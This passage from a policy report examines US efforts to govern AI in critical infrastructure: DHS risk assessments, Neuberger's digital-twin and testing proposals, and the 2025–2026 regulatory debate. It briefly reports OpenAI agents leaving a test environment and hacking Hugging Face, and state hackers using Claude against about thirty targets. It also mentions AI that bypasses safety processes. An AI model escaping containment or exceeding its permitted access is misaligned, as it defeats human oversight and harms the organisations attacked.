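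| Identify uses of AI | 17 fully |
| Identify the potential risks | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | None fully |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

The agencies listed more than 150 beneficial uses for AI, along with precautions, but only one assessment estimated how likely any harm was. Without such an estimate, a regulator cannot tell whether the chlorine model needs a rule more urgently than a chatbot that answers questions about water bills. Neuberger's procedure depended on finding the gap in existing rules, and the first round of assessments did not show how large or serious it was.

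Agencies told GAO that 90 days had been too short and that they had little data on how their sectors used AI. DHS had also not asked for likelihood in its template. These are fair excuses for a first attempt, and DHS agreed to improve its guidance. One useful finding from the assessments was that operators had mostly adopted AI for tasks they had already partly automated and expected more complex uses to come later.

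DHS published 28 pages of guidelines for operators in April 2024. They covered attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and the design of AI that fails safely, according to SC Media. The law firm Hogan Lovells listed the design problems DHS had in mind, including brittle systems, inconsistent maintenance, weaknesses in the supply chain, and relying on AI too much or too little. The precautions in the sector assessments were similar to those Neuberger had named. They included validating models, tracking the sources of their data, having people monitor automated processes, keeping backup systems, and having a switch to shut the AI off.

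In November 2024, DHS added a framework that divided responsibilities among five groups, including cloud providers and AI developers. It partly solved the utility's problem by giving developers a list of recommended practices, but the list was voluntary. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reported that Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland security, said it was up to companies to adopt the practices.

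None of this bound operators or developers. The order's infrastructure provisions applied only to agencies, which had to write assessments and guidelines. The 240-day period for steps towards a mandate ended in late December 2024, less than four weeks before Biden left office, without a mandate.

### How far the comparison with cybersecurity holds

Neuberger's argument drew on what happened when infrastructure went online. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used the same history in an October 2024 workshop report. Network connections let operators monitor and run equipment remotely, but they also gave attackers new ways in. Connecting an AI model to the same equipment could give attackers more.

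The objections concern what a regulator would require. Ian Swanson (2023), then chief executive of Protect AI, told a House committee that tampering with algorithms and manipulating data were "fundamentally different" from conventional cybersecurity concerns. His company sells security products for AI, so he had a commercial reason to stress the difference, but the technical literature supports him on some points. The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, an early 2024 paper from a free-market research centre, quoted a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as finding that a full theoretical understanding of machine learning's vulnerabilities "is lacking". It added that a weakness in a general-purpose model can pass into the specialised versions that other companies build from it.

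One difference is that an AI model's failures are harder to predict. When ordinary dosing software fails, an engineer can usually find the line of code that did something its author did not intend. A model can recommend a dangerous dose with no coding error and no attacker, because the storm was unlike anything in its training data, and a security test that checks only for intruders would miss this.

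Flaws in AI models are also harder to repair. One of TSA's four outcomes for pipelines was to patch known flaws in order of priority. This assumes that a patch exists, but for a model there often is none. The Mercatus Center cited a CSET researcher's finding that developers often cannot identify weaknesses until they have finished training a model, and that fixing them often means retraining it at considerable expense. A utility could not retrain the model itself and would have to wait for its supplier.

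Regulators also had no agreed test to require for AI models, as Neuberger admitted. At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in February 2024, she said it was "difficult to say what is adequate testing" before a model is ready. Yong (2024), in *White House advisor*, reported that she also asked how to keep testing a model after it is released. Her comparison of security standards with seatbelts and airbags is weaker for AI, because car regulators have crash tests and a pass mark.

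These objections are stronger against a rule that tries to certify the model itself than against rules about the equipment around it. A plant can install a separate controller that blocks any dose above a fixed limit, and a sensor that raises an alarm when too much chlorine remains in the water. Both devices work whether or not anyone understands the model, and an inspector can test them. Requiring them would be close to a performance-based rule, with safe water as the outcome. This approach suits a model with one narrow job, but a general-purpose model that advises operators on everything from maintenance to emergencies has no single output to limit.

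The Mercatus Center accepted that the danger to infrastructure might justify regulating AI there. Its main complaint was that the official sectors covered too much. They include power and water but also casinos, shopping centres and makers of perfume and car paint, and three of the 16 account for more than half of the American economy by official figures. It wanted a much shorter list of systems the country cannot do without. TSA had avoided the problem by choosing fewer than 100 pipeline operators. The AI order applied to all 16 sectors and left agencies to set their own priorities, and the missing estimates of likelihood suggest they had not yet found a way to do so.

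### Whether early rules would slow useful AI

Rules for a young technology can also delay its benefits. The Mercatus Center pointed to Google, which used AI to predict the output of its wind farms 36 hours ahead and raised its revenue per megawatt-hour by 20%. It also cited a report that uncertainty over AI regulation had led 44% of large companies to briefly pause deployment decisions. The center expected a law covering all critical infrastructure to cause longer delays, perhaps years, while companies waited to learn whether it applied to them. The 44% figure is about AI regulation in general, so it is weak evidence of how a water utility would respond to a rule on chlorine dosing.

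At Harvard Law School in April 2024, Neuberger said the order dealt with risks early because adding security, safety and trust afterwards is "far harder", according to Nakoulima, Olmos and Yoon in *Biden National Security Official Discusses AI and Cybersecurity at Harvard Law School*. She gave no figures for the cost. In Barcelona, she had criticised a "deploy first, check later" approach to critical services and said that governments had often failed to protect children and other vulnerable people from the harms of social media.

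The critics' point about retraining supports her case, because if a flaw is expensive to fix in a finished model, it is better to find it before a plant depends on that model. The most critical systems still made little use of AI in early 2024, so a new rule would have disrupted little. But for the same reason, regulators had little experience to draw on and might have required the wrong things.

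She also saw risk in delay. She told the CSIS audience in 2023 that she had learned as the NSA's chief risk officer that "there's a risk of doing and there's a risk of not doing". She was talking about old internet protocols, but the same is true of a plant that keeps using a worse dosing method because approval for a better one takes too long. No agency issued a rule of the kind she described, so her prediction and the critics' remain untested.

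### After the order's revocation

Neuberger left the White House on Friday 17 January 2025, according to Axios. President Trump revoked the AI order the following Monday, his first day in office. This ended the yearly AI assessments and the instruction to work towards a mandate. The agencies still have a general duty under a 2021 law to assess risks to their sectors, and they may include AI. Existing security rules also apply. For example, TSA's directive requires a pipeline company that installs a model on its control network to separate and monitor that network.

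The work on better assessments has nearly stopped. In February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation to DHS as open. A March 2025 presidential order had started a review of infrastructure policy, and the government had paused NSM-22, Biden's memorandum on minimum requirements, during the review. DHS now expected to complete the improvements by 31 March 2027, more than three years after agencies submitted the first assessments.

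Technical guidance has continued. In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which warns operators about models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes. In the chlorine example, drift might mean that the river changes over several years while the model keeps dosing for the conditions it was trained on. A test before deployment would not reveal this, so the operator has to keep checking. The guidance is voluntary.

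Trump's own order on AI security, signed on 2 June 2026, mainly addresses what advanced models can do to other software, rather than whether a utility's own model is safe to use. It set up a voluntary partnership in which the government, AI developers and infrastructure companies find and fix software vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It encourages developers to give the government and trusted partners early access to new models, and expressly rules out compulsory licensing or clearance before release.

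Finding more flaws helps only the operators who can fix them. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that consistent patching remains an unsolved problem for water treatment plants and school districts. It added that many of them are more vulnerable to lapses in basic security than to any flaw that AI might discover.

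## 2025 and 2026: measuring security with AI, and the argument over new rules

At a conference on AI on 4 June 2025, five months after leaving the White House, Neuberger said she had no confidence that any part of American infrastructure could withstand a cyberattack. Her reasons, as reported in Route Fifty's *‘I do not have confidence’ that US infrastructure is cyber-secure*, were that the technology is old, some of it was not designed to be connected to the internet, and industrial systems still have weaker protection than office networks.

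In January she had reported that every pipeline, and most railways and airports, met their sectors' baseline requirements. The two statements are compatible because a baseline covers which precautions an operator has taken, but not whether a skilled attacker would get past them or how long the service would then be down. She said at the same conference that there "wasn't a way to really measure" that under Biden (Livesay, 2025, *Former NSC cyber official Neuberger sees opportunity for AI-driven ‘reboot’*).

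She gave an example in *Cyber Resilience in an AI World*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the president asked her how likely Russian cyberattacks on the United States were. She recalled that she had no answer because only pipelines had the new minimum requirements and the government had "zero visibility" into the baseline of every other sector. This is slightly overstated, since a few sectors already had binding rules, though compliance records would hardly have answered the president's question. The podcast is undated, but it must have been recorded between January and early June 2026, because Neuberger introduced herself as a senior adviser to the firm, a post she held until June, and another guest referred to her August 2025 essay as last year's.

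### Attacking a copy of the system

That essay, *China Is Winning the Cyberwar*, appeared in Foreign Affairs and began with Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that penetrated American telephone networks and copied conversations. Investigators link the campaign to the Chinese government. Neuberger was more worried about Chinese malware in energy, water, pipeline and transport systems. The malware showed little sign of gathering intelligence and seemed designed for sabotage in a crisis, for example over Taiwan.

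China's government watches its own networks for such intrusions. American law bars the government from monitoring many private networks without the owner's consent, and Neuberger did not want to copy the Chinese system. She proposed instead using digital twins, software replicas of physical systems that use live sensor data to behave as the real ones would.

She proposed building digital twins of several hundred of the most sensitive systems, with their owners' cooperation. Security teams cannot safely attack a working power station, so they would attack its twin to learn which flaws would cause a major disruption. Owners with limited money could then fix those first. She wanted the Department of Energy, which already has models of the electricity grid, to start there. In the 2026 podcast, she added AI agents that would attack continuously from outside and inside the network, which had been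 too expensive to do with human testers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI agents make 100 attempts on each of three flaws in the twin of a small water utility.

| Flaw | Successful attempts | Hours without water after a success | Cost of the fix | Average outage avoided per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default password on the pump controls | 60 | 30 | $2,000 | 9 hours |
| Outdated software on the dosing controller | 10 | 48 | $40,000 | 0.12 hours |
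| Unpatched billing server | 80 | 0 | $5,000 | None |

The password flaw causes an average loss of 18 hours per attempt (60% of 30), so a $2,000 fix avoids 9 hours for every $1,000 spent. A scanner that ranked flaws by how easily an attacker could exploit them would put the billing server first. The twin ranks it last because customers still have water when the billing system fails.

That ranking depends on the accuracy of the digital twin. If a contractor once connected the billing server to the pumps and nobody recorded it, the twin will miss the most dangerous route into the plant. Neuberger acknowledged that twins need detailed data which owners may consider proprietary, and that the partnerships would take time to build. Attackers would also have a reason to steal an accurate twin, since it would show them where to start.

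In her 2025 Payne lecture at Stanford University, she paired the twins with a national alert system that would identify and block attacks on the most critical infrastructure in real time. *Event Recap*, from CISAC, the Stanford centre that hosted the lecture, noted that a democracy has to defend infrastructure it does not own, operate or monitor. She left this tension unresolved. The alert system does not avoid the difficulty, but the twins avoid some of it because an owner can agree to share a model without opening its live network to the government.

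### Recovery within four to six hours

In the podcast, Neuberger set a benchmark of four to six hours for a critical power, water or pipeline company to recover from a disruption. Colonial Pipeline had taken days to recover. In the invented example, the attack on the pump controls might stop the water for 30 hours because staff have to re-enter every setting by hand. A tested backup might cut that to five hours, which would meet the benchmark even if the attacker got in.

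The benchmark would become a performance-based rule if a regulator adopted it. But Neuberger did not explain how she arrived at the figure, and one figure may not suit every service. A town with a day's water in its tanks can wait longer than a hospital without power. Her fellow guest Sam Jones, the chief executive of Method Security, said the period should depend on the industry and how critical the service is. In tests, operators can use a digital twin to time how long software takes to restore, but not how long a technician takes to reach a remote pumping station, so they would still have to rehearse with real staff.

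### Required or voluntary testing

Jones said companies in critical sectors "need to be held accountable" for continuous testing, and suggested that nationally certified teams test critical infrastructure and every publicly traded company. For a water plant with a single IT employee, he thought the answer was probably "enforced deployment" of government-managed technology. His company sells automated attack testing, so a mandate would bring it customers. But EPA's critics made the same point about small utilities in 2023, although they drew the opposite conclusion.

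Neuberger said she loved his point about testing. She wanted infrastructure companies to look for the weaknesses first and "then to tell us" how likely a lasting disruption was. She did not say the law should require either.

She still supports mandates. In the Foreign Affairs essay, she credits the Biden-era requirements with improving basic protections, objects that some key sectors have no duty to monitor their own networks, and asks regulators to inspect more consistently where rules exist. But she doesn't propose a law to close those gaps, and she notes that Congress has shown little interest in one. The new measures she proposes depend on owners' consent. She has also described the earlier rules generously. In the essay she called the water requirements paused, and in May 2026 she listed water among the sectors where her team had updated old regulations, though EPA had withdrawn its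 water rule in October 2023.

The cyberattack on Change Healthcare, one of Neuberger's own examples, shows why the choice matters. The company handles about a third of American medical transactions, and the attack disrupted hospital billing and prescriptions across the country. The attackers got in through an account that needed only a password. Neuberger said an AI monitor could now find and lock such accounts. It could, but so could a much simpler program, and a rule requiring a second form of login would have covered the account without any AI. AI makes these weaknesses easier to find, but a company still needs a reason to look for them.

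She was more specific about obstacles to sharing data. Defenders using AI need to combine information from many companies, and she said that HIPAA, the American law on health information, and GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, prevent some of that sharing, particularly across borders. She gave no example of an attack that had succeeded because of either law. She considered antitrust law less of an obstacle, though telephone companies had cited it after Salt Typhoon. Government lawyers had concluded that companies compete on their products, not their cybersecurity, and the Justice Department told the chief executives so. Jai Ramaswamy, the podcast's host and a16z's chief legal officer, replied that such guidance is not binding and that the next administration may read the law differently. Neuberger agreed that companies could fairly ask for the assurance again.

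### Her posts and the firm's position

Neuberger joined a16z as a part-time senior adviser in August 2025, according to Axios' *Former top Biden cyber official joins VC firm Andreessen Horowitz* (2025). In June 2026 she became a general partner and the firm's first head of global affairs. A speaker biography from before the promotion, in Webex's *Geo-Politics & AI*, also lists her as a strategic adviser to Cisco, which makes network equipment and security products.

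The firm invests in companies that would benefit from more spending on cybersecurity. It led the first funding round of Jones's company, according to Axios' *Cyber specialist Method Security raises $26 million* (2025). Another partner, Zane Lackey, sits on the board of Neo, which sells software that finds and controls AI agents on a company's computers, according to Fortune's *Neo raises 100 million to hunt the zombie AI agents* (2026).

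In December 2025, a16z published a nine-part plan for federal AI law. The firm wants Congress to set a national framework and has warned about a patchwork of state laws. It argues that existing law should apply when people use AI to do harm, and that any new law should be based on evidence and target harmful uses. General partner David Ulevitch, speaking for himself about cyber conflict, told Axios, "We can't regulate our way to victory". Neuberger's announcement, *Technology is Security, for America and Her Allies*, discusses alliances and the spread of American technology, but not requirements for infrastructure.

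She has, however, implied that the 2023 AI order, which she helped to draft and defended while in office, concentrated on the risks of AI and largely left out the benefits, according to Axios' *Anne Neuberger joins a16z to lead global affairs*. Digital twins, or replicas, of energy and water systems are still among her priorities in Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *What Winning the AI Race Really Means*, an interview she gave in her new job as a general partner.

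### Her May 2026 interview on regulating AI

Neuberger's longest discussion of AI rules was with the journalist Chuck Todd, in The Chuck Toddcast's *Interview Only w/ Miriam Vogel & Anne Neuberger* (2026), released on 13 May. She proposed that regulators go through each sector's rules and update them for AI, as she had done for cybersecurity. Old railway rules, she said, had controlled who held the key to a mechanical signal box, and her team's update required secure logins for digital signals. Lending rules already require a bank to explain a decision and to know what data lies behind it. Other sectors lack such rules, and she said they needed transparency about training data.

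Todd asked whether AI models should need approval before release, as new medicines do from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). She doubted it, saying of models and drugs that "one changes so continuously and one takes time to develop and test". This is a good argument against a single approval that lasts for years, but a weaker one against testing, since a product that keeps changing needs more tests. In 2024 she had asked how to keep testing models after release. In the Todd interview she said that models themselves also have to be safe, but did not say who should check this or whether the check should be compulsory.

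Asked about new legislation, Neuberger said she usually looks first for a faster way to protect the public, because laws lag so far behind technology. That is close to the firm's position, but it is also the reasoning behind her 2021 chart of legal powers. She did not argue for simply leaving companies alone, however. She praised the government's power to bring companies together, and said officials at those meetings can say "we can regulate this" if the companies do not act.

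### Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers

Much of this programme assumes that AI will help defenders more than it helps attackers. Neuberger argued this in early 2025, in The Record's *Anne Neuberger on AI*, and has repeated it since. Both sides begin by searching for the same flaws, but an attacker needs only one way into a network, while a defender has to check every possible way in. Defenders also still do much of their work by hand, so automation has more to improve.

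The argument is about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and defenders could gain more and still be behind. Neuberger's optimism has always depended on defenders moving quickly, and she told Todd that they faced "a painful path". Two senior Pentagon officials shared her optimism in May 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Top Pentagon tech officials optimistic Mythos-style AI tools will improve cyber defense* (2026). Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026.

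Attackers have made progress too. Nguyen recounts in *Scaling Intelligence* that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model against about thirty targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. A later essay in Foreign Affairs warned that autonomous agents could soon outpace the people defending against them. Neuberger proposes automating the defence as well, for instance by locking a suspicious account at once and investigating afterwards. In a power station, that could lock out the engineer who is keeping the turbines running. Jones pointed out that even a low error rate produces many mistakes when a system makes so many decisions.

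Two events in October 2026 give a better test than either side's predictions.

On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). But word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but found no mass exploitation. Defenders using AI found the flaws first and seem to have succeeded in this case, despite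 the disruption, on web servers that their owners can usually update within hours.

The day after the PHP release, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked security proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. A proof covers every input of a stated kind, while a test tries only some, and a separate program checks each step of the proof. For one library, the proof rules out memory errors in certain test programs for any input up to a set size. Lipner said that tools still miss errors of this kind after decades. Anthropic noted in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that such proofs used to take experts years. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it found.

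This is the stronger evidence for Neuberger's claim, because it reduces the asymmetry she started from. A defender with a proof that rules out one kind of flaw no longer has to find every such flaw individually. But each proof covers only the property it states, so a utility can still run proven software with a default password. The 123 libraries are also a small part of the software a utility runs.

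Both cases also involved open-source code, which anyone can inspect. The control software in a hospital or water plant is often closed and hard to update. Neuberger told Todd that efforts to fix common software had left out the specialised programs each sector runs on top of it, and that a patch can have side effects in a factory. She suggested using AI to simulate the patch before installing it. The evidence from October therefore supports her argument about the makers of widely used software, but doesn't yet show much about the operators of infrastructure.

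They may not have long before China catches up. Neuberger estimated that Chinese open-source models were about six months behind the American ones. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China will match the new models' hacking abilities in slightly less than a year, if it has not already done so.

### The dispute over rules in late 2026

The Trump administration wants AI in infrastructure quickly and without new mandates. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September that officials were working to get models "deployed throughout sectors as quickly as possible" to secure systems (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). He also told chief executives to find out which AI agents run on their networks and what those agents may access. His office has one pilot project for defence infrastructure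 and another for rural hospitals.

Two days later he explained his objection to regulation. He said that once government enters the field, it tends to want to "adjust the dials directly", which is hard to reverse and would slow innovation (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). The recent history of cybersecurity rules gives little support to his claim that regulation is hard to reverse, since TSA rewrote its pipeline directive and EPA and OMB withdrew their requirements. Rules for AI models might be harder to undo.

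Those who want more from government have different proposals. Experts and operators protested in 2025 when the administration scrapped the partnership framework for infrastructure. Pressure grew after July 2026, when OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That September, in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers called for clear accountability and safeguards against autonomous AI. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would update each sector's security plan to cover AI-enabled hacking, according to Threat Beat's *Director’s Note*. Companies' incentives often do not match the country's long-term need for resilience, according to the National Academies, which advise the government on science, and this is a reason to doubt that goodwill will be enough.

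Another proposal would make AI itself the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, covering leading models, data centres and chips, with CISA as the lead agency. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation published the proposal, by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, in August, as Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Kelly and Maksimov argue that so many other sectors depend on a handful of models that one attack could spread across several sectors at once. Designation would bring AI companies free help with incidents and intelligence about threats. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expected at least the leading models to gain this status eventually, but predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead.

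Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would not by itself give the government power to compel anyone, as water's long-standing designation shows. It would also mainly protect AI companies from attack. Neuberger's approach instead starts with the regulator of the plant that uses the AI model.

For now the government has chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. TSA, by contrast, set the outcomes for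 pipelines before it assessed whether companies met them.
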